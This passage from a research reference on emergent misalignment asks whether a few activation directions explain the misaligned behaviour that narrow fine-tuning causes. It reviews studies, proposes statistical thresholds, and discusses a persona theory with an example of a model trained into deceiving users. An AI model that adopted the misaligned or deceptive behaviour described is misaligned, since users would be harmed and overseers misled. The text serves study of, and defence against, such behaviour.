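- Base model: the model that researchers start from, with its own size, family and earlier training.
- Method of finding the direction: a difference of means, an SAE or something else.

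An SAE has its own training seed, which can affect the directions it learns. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, a 2026 paper on SAE directions, compares SAEs that differ only in their training seed. With 512 latents, 91.8% of the directions in one SAE had a match in the other, but with 32,768 latents, only 54.5% did. *Aligned Training* (2026) also describes standard SAEs as unstable across seeds. OpenAI's SAE has 2.1 million latents, so a retrained version might not contain the toxic persona latent in the same form. Repeating the search with a second SAE would show whether the result depends on the first SAE's directions.

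For a fair comparison, the models must also have learned their training data equally well. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that broad misalignment usually increases as the training loss falls. Two datasets may therefore seem to have different effects only because the model fitted one of them better.

### Similar directions and interchangeable directions

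Two directions agree geometrically if their cosine similarity is high, and functionally if one can replace the other, so that ablating or adding a direction from one model has the expected effect in another.

High cosine similarity between two directions doesn't guarantee that they have the same effect on behavior, or vice versa. Two directions might have a cosine of 0.8 because both contain the same irrelevant component, such as a blunt writing style, while the parts that cause misbehavior differ. Removing either of two perpendicular directions from a model might stop its misbehavior if the misbehavior requires both.

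A cosine should also be compared with the right baseline. Nadaf compared how three published fine-tunes of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, trained on bad medical, financial and sports advice, had shifted the model's activations. The shifts scored 0.90 on an index of similarity, far above both the score of about 0.014 expected for random directions and the 0.11 measured for matched random LoRA adapters. The adapters are the better baseline because their score includes the similarity that the calculation itself creates.

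Estimation error has the opposite effect and makes directions look less alike. If two estimates have cosines $c_1$ and $c_2$ with the true directions, and their errors are independent, then

$$\text{measured cosine} \approx c_1 \times c_2 \times \text{true cosine}$$

With $c_1 = 0.9$ and $c_2 = 0.4$, a true cosine of 0.8 would appear as 0.29. Researchers can check for this shrinkage by splitting the answers in half, estimating each direction separately from each half, and comparing the two estimates.

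A raw cosine between directions from different base models tells us almost nothing, because training gives each network its own coordinates. *Measured or Real?* (2026) shows this with three image classifiers that differ only in their training seed. The correlation between matching coordinates averaged 0.003. After a rotation fitted on half of the test images, it was 0.813 on the other half. The networks had learned much the same features but stored them along different axes. Fine-tunes of one base model largely avoid this problem because they start from the same coordinates.

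### A grid of donors and recipients

The full test of functional agreement is a grid. Each row is a donor, the fine-tune that supplies the direction, and each column is a recipient, the fine-tune in which researchers remove it. Each cell contains the share removed. The numbers in this small example are invented:

| Direction from | Medical, seed 1 | Medical, seed 2 | Insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|
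| Medical, seed 1 | 70% | 60% | 10% |
| Medical, seed 2 | 58% | 68% | 12% |
| Insecure code | −5% | 0% | 50% |
| Random | 2% | 1% | 3% |

In the first column, the model's own direction removes 70% of the added misalignment. A direction from a second run on the same medical data, with a different seed, removes 58%, so 12 percentage points depend on the particular run. The insecure-code direction removes nothing, and most of that loss must come from the difference in data. The grid needs more than one seed per dataset to separate the effect of the run from the effect of the data.

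A second grid would show the share of misbehavior induced by adding each donor's shift to the original model. The two grids may differ, because a direction may suppress misbehavior without being able to cause it.

Ten fine-tunes of one base model are not ten independent replications. They begin with identical weights, so they inherit whatever persona directions that model happens to have. Nadaf makes this point about earlier evidence of agreement, which came from updates to a common starting point. If the results of $n$ fine-tunes of the same base model have a correlation of $\rho$, they provide about as much information about other base models as this many independent ones:

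$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n - 1)\rho}$$

With $\rho = 0.8$, ten fine-tunes count as only 1.2 independent ones. They still help test whether different data affects the same model in the same way.

### Three advice datasets and the same attention heads

Haseeb and Tahir tested whether misaligned fine-tunes also share the parts of the network that produce the misbehavior. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct separately on bad medical, financial and sports advice. For each fine-tune, they computed a misalignment direction at layer 23 of 36. They then copied the output of one attention head at a time from the fine-tune into the original model and measured how far this moved the activations toward the direction.

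Three of the 368 candidate heads appeared in the top five for all three fine-tunes. If the rankings were unrelated, the expected number would be about 0.001.

To test whether the heads matter, the researchers replaced the outputs of each fine-tune's top five heads with those the original model would have produced. Because this resets the heads rather than ablating them, it closely matches the definition of the share removed. The table gives misalignment rates for 144 answers to nine prompts.

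| | Medical | Financial | Sports |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 38.9% | 50.7% | 41.7% |
| Top five heads reset | 22.9% | 12.5% | 11.1% |
| Random heads reset, average of ten sets | 33.5% | 55.3% | 42.6% |

Assuming the original model never misbehaves on these prompts, the shares of misaligned behavior removed are 41%, 75% and 73%. Coherence did not fall. The medical result is clearly weaker, especially since intervening on random heads also lowered that model's rate a little.

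For the three shared heads, Haseeb and Tahir then built a grid of transfers between fine-tunes. For each entry, they copied the heads' outputs from one fine-tune (the donor) into another (the recipient) and measured what fraction of the effect of the recipient's own heads this restored. A value of 1 means the donor's heads worked as well as the recipient's.

| Heads from | Medical | Financial | Sports |
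|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 1.00 | 0.59 | 0.83 |
| Financial | 1.10 | 1.00 | 1.04 |
| Sports | 1.19 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

The heads are therefore largely interchangeable, but the outcome here is the log-probability margin for fixed answers, not the misalignment rate. Several estimates also have wide intervals, such as the estimate of 1.19, whose 95% interval runs from 0.78 to 1.67.

The design makes agreement easier to find. All three directions come from the same 50 pairs of answers written by the medical fine-tune, so they partly reflect the same differences in text. All three runs also used the same optimizer seed. Ranking the heads in a harmless fine-tune would show whether these heads carry misalignment in particular or any change in how the model gives advice.

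Sharing heads is also a weaker form of consistency than sharing a few directions, since each head can write into as many as 128 dimensions. All three datasets consist of advice, so the study cannot show whether insecure code uses the same heads.

### Advice and code in Li and colleagues' experiments

Li and colleagues made that comparison for directions. They dispute a 2025 claim by Anna Soligo and colleagues. In Li and colleagues' restatement, the claim is that models misaligned on different datasets yield highly similar directions, mostly with cosine similarities above 0.8, and that intervening along such a direction can increase or reduce misalignment.

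Their alternative starts with a prediction made before any harmful training. They took 822 user prompts that a model could plausibly answer in a harmful way. For each prompt, they recorded the original model's activation at the last token and measured its distance from the average activation on the training prompts, using 1 minus the cosine similarity. After fine-tuning, a judge scored how evil the model's answers were.

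Prompts closer to the training data got worse answers in all 12 combinations of model and dataset. The average rank correlation between distance and evilness was −0.73, compared with −0.07 for the models before fine-tuning. The correlation was computed on averages over groups of up to 20 prompts, at the layer where it was strongest, so distance would predict the answer to a single prompt less well. In the advice datasets, but not in insecure code, nearby prompts also tended to be more open-ended, which may itself leave more room for harmful answers.

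Li and colleagues then changed the format of the training data but kept its content. For example, they turned medical questions into requests to complete a function that returns the same bad advice. Across the models and datasets they tested, misalignment rates fell by 52.5% on average when the data was formatted as code instead of conversation.

Format also affected the directions. The table gives cosines between directions from fine-tunes of the same base model, averaged over layers. The "taste" dataset contains unpopular but harmless aesthetic preferences.

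| Base model | Datasets | Average cosine | Range over layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3.1-32B | Medical and financial | 0.77 | 0.73 to 0.82 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | Medical and insecure code | −0.04 | −0.10 to 0.02 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | Financial and insecure code | 0.18 | 0.09 to 0.37 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Medical and taste | 0.80 | 0.74 to 0.86 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Medical and medical in code format | 0.46 | 0.36 to 0.63 |
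| Qwen2.5-32B | Medical and taste in code format | −0.12 | −0.31 to −0.06 |

The directions from the advice datasets are almost as similar as the earlier claim predicts, while those from medical advice and insecure code are not similar at all. The taste dataset contains harmless opinions about music. In conversational format, it produces nearly the same direction as dangerous medical advice, but the same content in code format produces a direction that points slightly the other way. Part of what the "misalignment" direction captures may therefore be a style of answering rather than an intention to harm.

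Li and colleagues also tested whether directions from different datasets have the same effect when ablated. Olmo's medical fine-tune had a misalignment rate of 4.48%. Ablating its own direction at layer 32 lowered the rate to 1.30%, while ablating the insecure-code direction at the same layer raised it to 15.28%. If the original model's rate was close to zero, the shares of misalignment removed are 71% and −241%.

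This is good evidence against a direction that works everywhere, but it doesn't show why the rate rose. Ablating the insecure-code direction may have removed something that restrains the medical fine-tune, or it may have caused general damage. A reset, and a random control that moves the activations equally far, would help distinguish these explanations. The result also comes from a single recipient with a low starting rate.

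The fine-tuning method also matters. Li and colleagues used full fine-tuning, but when Drake and Eberstadt trained a Qwen model on insecure code, only LoRA moved it toward the persona. Some of the disagreement between advice and code might therefore disappear with LoRA. Estimation error could also have lowered the cosines for insecure code, but it cannot easily explain a cosine that is negative at every layer.

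### The contrast with prompted evil personas

If fine-tuning simply switched on an evil persona, a fine-tuned model should behave like a model playing that persona. Li and colleagues compared four models fine-tuned on insecure code with the original models, which they prompted either with an instruction to act evil or with eight evil answers. The table gives the rank correlation between a question's distance from the insecure-code data and how evil the answer is, this time on 2,000 unfiltered user prompts.

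| Condition | Qwen3.5-27B | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | Olmo-3.1-32B | Gemma-3-27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned on insecure code | −0.86 | −0.64 | −0.65 | −0.84 |
| Told to act evil | −0.08 | −0.28 | −0.66 | 0.69 |
| Shown eight evil answers | 0.23 | −0.01 | 0.77 | 0.72 |

Li and colleagues conclude that emergent misalignment is not a general evil persona, because only fine-tuning produces a consistently negative correlation. The average correlations support this conclusion: −0.75 for fine-tuning, −0.08 for the instruction to act evil and 0.43 for the examples. But in Olmo, the instruction produced the same pattern as fine-tuning. Its average is near zero because the correlation was strongly negative in Olmo and strongly positive in Gemma, so the average doesn't show that distance is irrelevant to prompted personas.

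The contrast rules out a persona that is equally active on every question, but not one that fine-tuning has tied to a certain kind of question. This is because an instruction in the prompt applies to the whole conversation, while training data can teach a model when to adopt the persona. To test for such a persona, one could measure the persona direction's activity on each prompt and check whether distance still predicts evilness among prompts with equal activity.

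When Li and colleagues added random tokens to the eight usual questions or paraphrased them, evilness changed considerably, but distance barely predicted the changes (correlations from −0.23 to 0.07). Projections onto the usual misalignment direction predicted them somewhat better in most cases (−0.06 to 0.69). The best predictor was a new direction in the original model's activations, fitted separately for each fine-tune (0.33 to 0.75). Li and colleagues argue against a universal direction, but their results show that a single direction can predict a good deal about one fine-tune.

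### A direction for each family of datasets

Defenders can reply that a direction may hold within a family of related datasets. Li and colleagues' own cosine of 0.77 between medical and financial advice fits this, as do the results of Nadaf and of Haseeb and Tahir. BLOCK-EM's twenty latents, which reduced misalignment in six domains, suggest a family can be fairly broad. The claim would then be that each family has its own few directions, which is weaker than claiming that a single persona explains all of them, but still useful.

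Deciding which datasets belong to the same family is difficult. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) describes experiments that varied both the topic of the training data and the task, such as tutoring or writing critiques. Misalignment transferred readily to other topics when the task stayed the same, but dropped sharply when the task changed. This suggests grouping datasets by task.

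Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) found different groups in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on six datasets and asked each model which of two AI systems it resembled, one harmless and one harmful. The models trained on financial, sports and medical advice chose the harmful system in 96 to 100% of trials. Those trained on insecure code, security advice and legal advice always chose the harmless one, although they often gave harmful answers. Llama 3.1 70B showed a similar split. Because legal and security advice grouped with code on this test, the difference between advice and code cannot fully explain the split.

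Weckauff and colleagues also found that a linear classifier trained to detect harmful behavior in one fine-tune's activations worked well on the others. Within each model, the direction for harmful behavior was nearly perpendicular to the direction for the model's description of itself. All six datasets might therefore shift a shared harm direction while only some also shift the model's description of itself, which would fit a version of the claim with two or more directions. However, a classifier can detect harmful content without identifying its cause, and each fine-tune had only one seed.

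Nadaf's results on code are mixed. In the original model, the subspaces for a reckless speaker overlapped strongly across code and three kinds of advice. The average overlap was 0.513, compared with 0.0008 for random subspaces, and a shared subspace captured 89% of the code subspace. The model thus has a common representation of recklessness that includes coding. But when Nadaf trained on two domains at once, financial and sports data reinforced each other, while the pairs that included code showed no such effect.

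Researchers have to define the families before they compare the directions. Otherwise, they could explain any failed transfer by putting the donor and recipient into different families. Li and colleagues' reformatted data is a good way to test whether format determines the family. If it does, insecure code rewritten as advice should produce a direction close to the medical one, and ablating that direction should reduce misalignment in the medical fine-tune.

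### Moving a direction between model families

A direction found in one base model has to be translated before it can be used in another. Syed fine-tuned four small models from different families on insecure code and used the average change in each model's activations from before to after training as that model's direction. Syed then translated directions between models by fitting a linear map between their activations on the same 115 prompts.

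Within each model, subtracting its own direction reduced the number of answers containing unwanted code:

| Model | Original model | Fine-tuned | Direction subtracted | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 4 | 70 | 32 | 58% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 4 | 83 | 32 | 65% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 4 | 49 | 28 | 47% |
| Ministral-3-3B | 4 | 55 | 17 | 75% |

Random directions of the same length had much less effect, though the result for Gemma depended on which random direction Syed used. Adding the direction to the original model had no effect in three of the families but raised the count from 4 to 14 in Qwen. The share induced was therefore about 15% in Qwen and zero elsewhere.

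Six of the twelve transfers between families also appeared to work, but random or perpendicular directions of the same length achieved at least half the reduction in all six. These transfers are therefore not strong evidence for a universal direction, even though Qwen's direction reduced Llama's count from 79 to 33, almost as much as Llama's own direction did. Transfers were also lopsided. Gemma's direction reduced Qwen's count by 43, while Qwen's had no effect on Gemma.

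These experiments provide little evidence about whether a shared persona exists. Each model's activations have over a thousand coordinates, far too many for 115 prompts to determine the map well. Syed also edited only the last prompt token at the last layer, where an edit can directly change only the first token of the answer. The measured outcome was unwanted code rather than misalignment, since the Qwen model also inserted code into 7 of 15 answers to harmless factual questions. A better test would fit the map on many thousands of ordinary texts, intervene at a middle layer and measure the usual misalignment rate.

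Vetter and colleagues searched each model separately instead of translating between models. Their most effective latents had quite different labels in different models, so similar searches can succeed in several model families without finding the same persona.

### Whether the behavior is stable enough to explain

A direction cannot account for the same share of misalignment in every run if some runs produce hardly any. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* reports the largest test of whether this happens. Its experiments covered twelve open models with 4 to 671 billion parameters. Each was trained with LoRA on insecure code and separately on secure code, with two seeds for all but one model. The models completed 240 sentences such as "When my existence is threatened, I would", and a judge scored each completion from 0 to 10 for alignment. The table shows how much lower each model scored when trained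 on insecure code than when trained on secure code.

| Model | Parameters | First seed | Second seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 671 billion | 3.06* | 4.42* |
| Qwen3-235B | 235 billion | 1.02* | 1.21* |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 70 billion | 0.99 | 2.06* |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 671 billion | 1.34 | 2.29* |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 30 billion | 0.34 | 1.00* |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 70 billion | 0.33 | −0.37 |

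An asterisk marks statistically significant misalignment, which none of the other six models showed. By this standard, only two of the twelve models became misaligned consistently, and three became misaligned with one seed but not the other.

The count of two slightly understates how consistent the models were. Llama-3.1-70B only just missed significance with its first seed (p = 0.051), and all three inconsistent models moved in the expected direction with both seeds. But changing only the seed doubled the effect in one of them and tripled it in another. Because the size of the effect is the denominator of the share, estimates of the share could differ greatly between such runs.

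Training on bad medical advice misaligned all twelve models, making it much more dependable than training on insecure code. This is partly because the test sentences, like the medical advice, concern safety and harm, so some of the effect may not be emergent in the strict sense. Larger models were more susceptible to both kinds of data. Insecure code consistently misaligned only the two models above 200 billion parameters, in the table's first two rows, while most searches for directions use models of 32 billion or fewer. This complicates comparisons between advice and code, because the code direction may come from a model that shows little misaligned behavior.

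*An Emergent Mirage* raises a different concern, that training data can teach a model things besides harm. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on bad financial advice, then good, then bad again. At first, 40 good examples seemed enough to realign the model, and the second round of bad advice had little effect. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. Once the researchers matched the lengths, the second round of bad advice made the model misaligned again.

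A difference of means also picks up differences in answer length, so directions from several datasets could agree because the datasets share the same length imbalance. Matching answers by length before averaging them would rule out this explanation. Matching them by tone and vocabulary would be harder but also worthwhile.

*An Emergent Mirage* also tracked the LoRA weights during training. Earlier work had reported that these weights turned suddenly when misalignment appeared. In the new runs, the weights turned at around step 200, but this did not coincide with the change in behavior, and they turned many more times in later rounds. This is evidence against treating such a turn as a sign that misalignment is emerging. It is only weak evidence against persona directions, which are directions in activations and could change smoothly even when the weights do not. The study used only one base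 model.

Even when the overall rate is stable, models may fail on different questions. Zhang and colleagues predicted each question's score from the original model's activations, explaining 20 to 50% of the variance. But fine-tunes on different data did not fail on the same questions, so the original model alone does not determine the result. A grid should therefore include results for each question.

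### How many runs a general claim needs

Two training seeds can reveal instability but are too few to measure it well. Suppose the share of misaligned behavior removed has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points across runs. The 95% interval for the mean then extends about 90 points to either side with two seeds, 25 with three and 12 with five. Three seeds are a reasonable minimum for each dataset, with five or more for the main result.

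A claim that findings generalize across datasets needs at least two datasets from each of several families. With only one per family, researchers can't distinguish differences between families from differences between individual datasets. Two advice datasets, two code datasets and two in a third format would be a good start. At least one dataset should have harmless counterparts matched in length and style.

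It is harder to generalize across base models than across seeds or datasets because each model family provides only one reasonably independent test. If a direction passes in all $n$ families tested, and these are a random sample, the 95% lower confidence limit on the proportion of families in which it would pass is $0.05^{1/n}$. That is 37% for three families, 55% for five and 74% for ten. Passing in five out of five families would therefore support a claim about most families, but not about nearly all.

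Fine-tuning five model families on six datasets with three seeds each takes 90 fine-tunes. Domingues and colleagues trained 104, so this is feasible, at least for mid-sized models. Each family has 18 fine-tunes, and pairing every donor with every recipient gives a grid of 324 cells. At 400 answers per cell, the five grids would require about 650,000 answers. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* evaluated a million or more.

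Averaging such a grid would discard much of its information. Suppose a direction removes 80% of the misalignment in nine fine-tunes but has a share of −240% in the tenth, about as bad as the reversal in Olmo. The average of 48% would suggest a moderate effect that no fine-tune showed. Using the direction on an unfamiliar model would probably reduce the misalignment but might more than triple it. Studies should therefore report every cell and repeat any that has a negative share with new seeds to check whether the reversal is real.

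## How large a share establishes the claim

Suppose a careful study finds that resetting a direction removes 60% of the misalignment that fine-tuning added, with an interval from 52% to 67%. Whether this establishes the few-directions claim depends on how strong a version of the claim is meant, and researchers on emergent misalignment have not agreed on a threshold for any version. Medical statisticians have debated nearly the same question for decades, and interpretability researchers have faced a form of it.

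### The 50% and 75% bars in medicine

Clinical trials often measure a surrogate endpoint, such as cholesterol, which changes sooner than the outcome patients care about, such as heart attacks. A surrogate is only useful if the treatment affects the outcome largely by changing the surrogate, so validating one resembles testing how much misaligned behavior a direction accounts for.

In 1989 the biostatistician Ross Prentice proposed a strict criterion: after adjusting for the surrogate, the treatment should have no remaining effect on the outcome. Freedman, Graubard and Schatzkin (1992), in *Statistical Validation of Intermediate Endpoints for Chronic Diseases*, pointed out that failing to detect a remaining effect does not prove there is none. They suggested estimating the proportion of the effect that the surrogate explains:

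$$\text{proportion explained} = 1 - \frac{\beta_{\text{adjusted}}}{\beta}$$

Here $\beta$ is the treatment's effect on the outcome, and $\beta_{\text{adjusted}}$ is its effect among patients with the same surrogate value. A surrogate passes if the lower end of the proportion's 95% interval exceeds a chosen threshold. The paper mentions 50% and 75% as possible thresholds but does not argue for either.

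Freedman and colleagues give the example of a trial of a cholesterol-lowering drug in 3,806 men. Adjusting for cholesterol levels at one year halved the drug's effect on heart disease, so the proportion explained was 50%. The confidence interval for that proportion ran from 7% to 591%, which they considered too wide to be useful. The drug's effect was only about two standard errors from zero, and they recommend at least four.

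Even a surrogate that truly explains the whole effect can easily fail to meet the higher threshold. The table gives its probability of passing, assuming a correlation of 0.9 between the adjusted and unadjusted estimates.

| Treatment effect, in standard errors | Passes the 50% bar | Passes the 75% bar |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 39% | 9% |
| 4 | 92% | 25% |
| 6 | 99.9% | 48% |
| 8 | about 100% | 73% |

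Language-model studies can measure the share much more precisely, because answers are easy to collect. If a fine-tuned model misbehaves in 160 of 400 answers and the original model in none, the effect is about 16 standard errors from zero. If a reset then leaves 48 misaligned answers, the share removed is 70%, with an interval from about 60% to 78%, which passes a 50% bar. But if the fine-tuned model gave only 20 misaligned answers, a drop to 3 would narrowly fail, because the share removed would be 85% with a lower limit just under 50%.

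A threshold also has to specify the scale on which the share is measured. Freedman and colleagues give a case in which the proportion explained is 50% on the log-odds scale and 73% on the excess-odds scale. Misalignment rates can produce a larger gap. Suppose the original model misbehaves 1% of the time, the fine-tuned model 40%, and the fine-tuned model after a reset 10%. The reset removes 30 of the 39 percentage points added by fine-tuning, or 77%. On the log-odds scale it removes 43%, so the same result would meet a 50% threshold in percentage points but not in log-odds.

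### Why statisticians turned away from the proportion

Buyse and Molenberghs (1998), in *Criteria for the Validation of Surrogate Endpoints in Randomized Experiments*, calculated the proportion explained for a trial of 190 patients with an eye disease. The surrogate was a loss of vision at six months, and the outcome was a larger loss at one year. The proportion was 45%, with an interval from −30% to 435%. With ten times as many patients, the interval would have been 22% to 75%. They also noted that a precise proportion requires a precise measurement of the treatment's effect on the final outcome, which would make the surrogate unnecessary.

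This contradiction doesn't arise for directions, because researchers want to explain an effect they can already measure.

A second objection is that the proportion explained "is not a proportion", as Molenberghs, Buyse and colleagues (2002) write in *Statistical challenges in the evaluation of surrogate endpoints in randomized trials*. They describe a surrogate that, together with the treatment, predicts each patient's outcome exactly, and show that its proportion explained can still take any positive value, depending on how much the surrogate varies between patients. This problem comes from adjusting for the surrogate statistically. The share removed by a reset avoids the problem because a reset changes the coordinate itself, although this share can also fall outside 0 to 100%.

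They prefer to test whether a treatment's effect on the surrogate predicts its effect on the outcome across many trials. The equivalent test here would be whether, across many fine-tunes, how far training moves a model along the direction predicts how much misalignment the training adds. This test would usefully supplement the share but not replace it, since a direction may track misbehavior without causing it.

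Germany's Institute for Quality and Efficiency in Health Care (IQWiG), which assesses the benefits of medical treatments, has proposed fixed thresholds for this kind of correlation. In its *Validity of surrogate endpoints in oncology* (2011), a surrogate is valid if the correlation is at least 0.85 and invalid if it is 0.7 or less. Between those values, its validity is unclear. These thresholds apply only if the validation study is highly reliable. The report also acknowledges that no threshold is generally accepted, and that a surrogate's validity doesn't readily transfer to other diseases or treatments.

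The thresholds are hard to reach. In *Evaluation of surrogate validation approaches accepted in German health technology assessment*, Buch and Schönstein (2025) simulated five trials of 1,000 patients each, with a true correlation of 0.85 and a drug that cut the hazard of death or disease progression by 30%. With the stricter way of calculating the interval, the surrogate met the easier of IQWiG's two standards of proof only about 40% of the time. Buch and Schönstein both work for the drug company Boehringer Ingelheim, which would benefit from lower thresholds. Some surrogates do reach very high values. The review *Use of surrogate endpoints in health technology assessment and reimbursement of treatments* reports that the effect on the rate of decline in kidney function explains 97% of the variation between trials in the effect on outcomes such as dialysis.

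### Faithful, complete and minimal circuits

Interpretability researchers face a similar problem when they claim that a circuit, a small part of a network, performs a task. In 2023 Kevin Wang and colleagues introduced three criteria for a circuit that identifies indirect objects in sentences:

- Faithfulness: the circuit alone performs the task about as well as the whole model.
- Completeness: the circuit contains everything the model uses for the task.
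- Minimality: the circuit contains nothing superfluous.

For a set of directions, faithfulness roughly corresponds to the share induced and completeness to the share removed. Minimality requires that every direction in the set contribute, which neither share measures. For example, a twenty-dimensional subspace might remove 80% of the misalignment even if only three of its dimensions account for that reduction.

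Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned similar criteria into statistical tests and applied them to six circuits. Programmers had built two into a model by hand, and researchers had found the other four in trained models. The strict tests checked whether the circuit and the full model were equally likely to outperform each other, whether the performance of the rest of the model was independent of the full model's, and whether every connection in the circuit mattered.

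The two hand-built circuits passed all three tests. None of the four discovered circuits passed the test of matching the full model. One of them, which continues repeated sequences, passed the other two tests. Another, which completes Python documentation, passed only the minimality test, and the remaining two passed none. About half the connections in a circuit for comparing years could be removed without making the circuit less faithful.

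The same four circuits look much better when compared with random circuits. Removing any of them did more damage than removing a random circuit of the same size from the rest of the model. Two were more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the whole model's connections. So a circuit can fail every strict test and still be far from arbitrary. A persona direction could likewise contribute to misbehavior without being the only mechanism behind it.

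Two of the strict tests share the weakness of Prentice's criterion, because a circuit passes when the test detects no difference or dependence. Shi and colleagues did not measure how often their tests miss a real one. A claim that nothing remains after removing a direction therefore needs an upper limit on how much could remain, because a nonsignificant difference is too easy to obtain.

Their comparison with random circuits also suggests how many random controls a study needs. A circuit passes if we can be 95% confident that it beats at least 90% of random ones. With 100 random draws it has to beat at least 96, and with 29 it has to beat them all. At the same confidence, beating a single random subspace supports only the claim that the chosen one beats at least 5% of random subspaces. This calculation uses only rankings, so it understates the evidence from a very large gap.

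### The case for and against a fixed bar

The best reason to set a threshold in advance is that people otherwise change it after seeing the result. If a direction accounts for 55% of the misalignment, a team that hoped for 80% can still call that "most", and a critic who would have accepted 50% can ask for 90%. Nadaf set several thresholds in advance, including a maximum overlap of 0.30 between the persona and style subspaces. The overlap was within that limit, but ablating the persona subspace during training did not meet the threshold for preserving the narrow behavior. Readers can recognize this as a failure because the threshold was already set.

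However, the right bar depends on how the result will be used, much as Gupta and colleagues argue that the evidence required depends on the claim. A direction that accounts for half of a model's misalignment would be an important discovery about how fine-tuning works, but it would be useless as the only safeguard in a medical chatbot. Under a single cut-off, 49% and 51% would also count as different findings, and researchers would have an incentive to try judges and layers until the share just passes.

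These arguments are compatible if researchers set the threshold in advance but choose it for a particular claim and use. IQWiG's unclear zone is also worth copying, because when a share's interval includes the threshold, it is unclear whether the share meets it.

A threshold on the share alone cannot show whether a model is safe. Suppose a model that never misbehaves is fine-tuned in two different ways, and each resulting model gives 1,000 answers. In the first, 400 answers are misaligned, and ablating a direction removes 360 of them. In the second, 40 are misaligned, and ablating the direction removes none. The share removed is 90% for the first model and 0% for the second, but both end up with a misalignment rate of 4%.

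The 40 answers that remain may also differ from the 360 that disappeared. Suppose the first fine-tune's misaligned answers were mostly insults and boasts, but 20 of them gave instructions for serious violence:

| | Before ablation | After ablation | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insults and boasts | 380 | 20 | 95% |
| Instructions for violence | 20 | 20 | 0% |
| All misaligned answers | 400 | 40 | 90% |

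If one violent answer does as much harm as 50 insults, the total harm falls by 26%, from 1,380 units to 1,020. The weight of 50 is arbitrary, but any weight above 1 makes the reduction in harm smaller than 90%. The violent answers might also come from a separate mechanism that the direction doesn't affect, in which case the direction wouldn't explain them.

### Explaining a behavior and controlling it

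An intervention can control misbehavior without showing what caused it, just as aspirin lowers a fever that a lack of aspirin did not cause. Raising OpenAI's assistant latent brought misalignment below 1%, but suppressing similar protective latents in the original model often caused little misalignment.

Explaining a fine-tune's behavior and controlling it also call for different experiments. To explain the behavior, researchers should change the direction by exactly as much as fine-tuning did and measure the share of the misbehavior this accounts for. To control the behavior, they can change the direction by any amount, and should judge the result by how much misbehavior remains, how serious the worst cases are, and how much the intervention weakens other abilities. A direction that accounts for only 40% of the misalignment could still be the basis of a good treatment if pushing against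 it more than offsets the other causes.

A good explanation doesn't guarantee a good treatment either. Buyse and Molenberghs describe two heart drugs, encainide and flecainide, that reduced irregular heartbeats as intended but more than tripled overall mortality. Similarly, an intervention on a model could improve its answers to the eight standard questions but make the model worse elsewhere.

The share may hardly matter for a third use, monitoring. If a direction becomes active because the model is already writing something harmful, removing the direction would not reduce the harmful behavior, so the share removed is zero, but a monitor could still use the direction to detect that behavior reliably.

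### How exhaustively personas explain behavior

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), written for Anthropic, treats emergent misalignment as one case of a broader theory about chatbots. In this theory, a language model learns to simulate many characters during pre-training, and later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. Further training then works like evidence about that character. Someone who slips security holes into code without being asked is more likely to be malicious, so training on such code makes the Assistant more malicious.

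Marks and colleagues ask how exhaustive this explanation is: would someone who fully understood the Assistant's traits, beliefs and goals ever be surprised by what the system does? They describe a range of views:

- On the "operating system" view, the network only runs a simulation, and any goals belong to the simulated characters.
- On the "shoggoth" view, named after a monster from horror fiction, the network has goals of its own and plays the Assistant to serve them.
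- On the "router" view, a fairly simple mechanism learns which character to bring forward, and its choices can serve a goal that no character has.

One of their examples illustrates the router view. Suppose a model can simulate Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge ends in 2020. Developers train the model to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. It could learn to play Alice as a liar, or to switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. In the second case, users are deceived although neither character lies. Ablating a direction for dishonest characters might then remove none of the deception, even though a direction that controls the switch could account for all of it.

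The evidence does not settle the question. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued a user's message in which a coin flip would decide between a harmless task and a plan to poison a city's water. It gave an 88% probability to the outcome that led to the harmless task and 1% to the other. Over many versions of the test, the pre-trained model typically stayed near 50% for each outcome. So the Assistant's preferences affect text that the Assistant is not supposed to be writing. On the shoggoth view, this happens because the network itself has acquired those preferences. On the operating system view, the Assistant's traits have leaked into other characters.

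Chat training also creates some features that the pre-trained model lacks. They made up less than 1% of features in one study that Marks and colleagues cite, but that figure doesn't measure how much behavior they account for. Marks and colleagues also warn of a possible bias in their own evidence. Features inherited from pre-training may be easier to interpret than new ones, so researchers may mostly find inherited features, which support the theory. The same bias could affect searches for persona directions that use an SAE trained on pre-training text, as OpenAI's did.

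Marks and colleagues say they are "genuinely uncertain" which view is right, and they do not quantify how much personas explain. They expect that much larger amounts of later training could make the theory less complete, although they did not notice its predictions of behavior getting worse as such training increased during 2025.

Neither the persona theory nor the few-directions claim implies the other. A character might be spread over hundreds of directions, and a few directions might represent a writing style or a switch rather than a character. A large share would therefore support the persona theory only if separate evidence showed that the directions represent a character.

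### Proposed bars for the five strengths

The thresholds in this table are this reference's own proposal. They are based partly on the medical and circuit precedents, but other numbers would also be defensible. Each limit is the lower end of a 95% interval, and each share is in percentage points of misalignment, after subtracting the average effect of the random controls.

| Strength of the claim | Required result | Controls | Replication |
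|---|---|---|---|
| The directions can produce misalignment | No share; the steered model's rate has a lower limit above every control's rate, with at least 90% of answers coherent | 30 random directions and several meaningful ones, all of equal length | New questions, not used to choose the direction or its strength |
| They contribute to it in a fine-tune | Share removed: lower limit above 0% | 30 random directions that move the activations equally far | Three training seeds |
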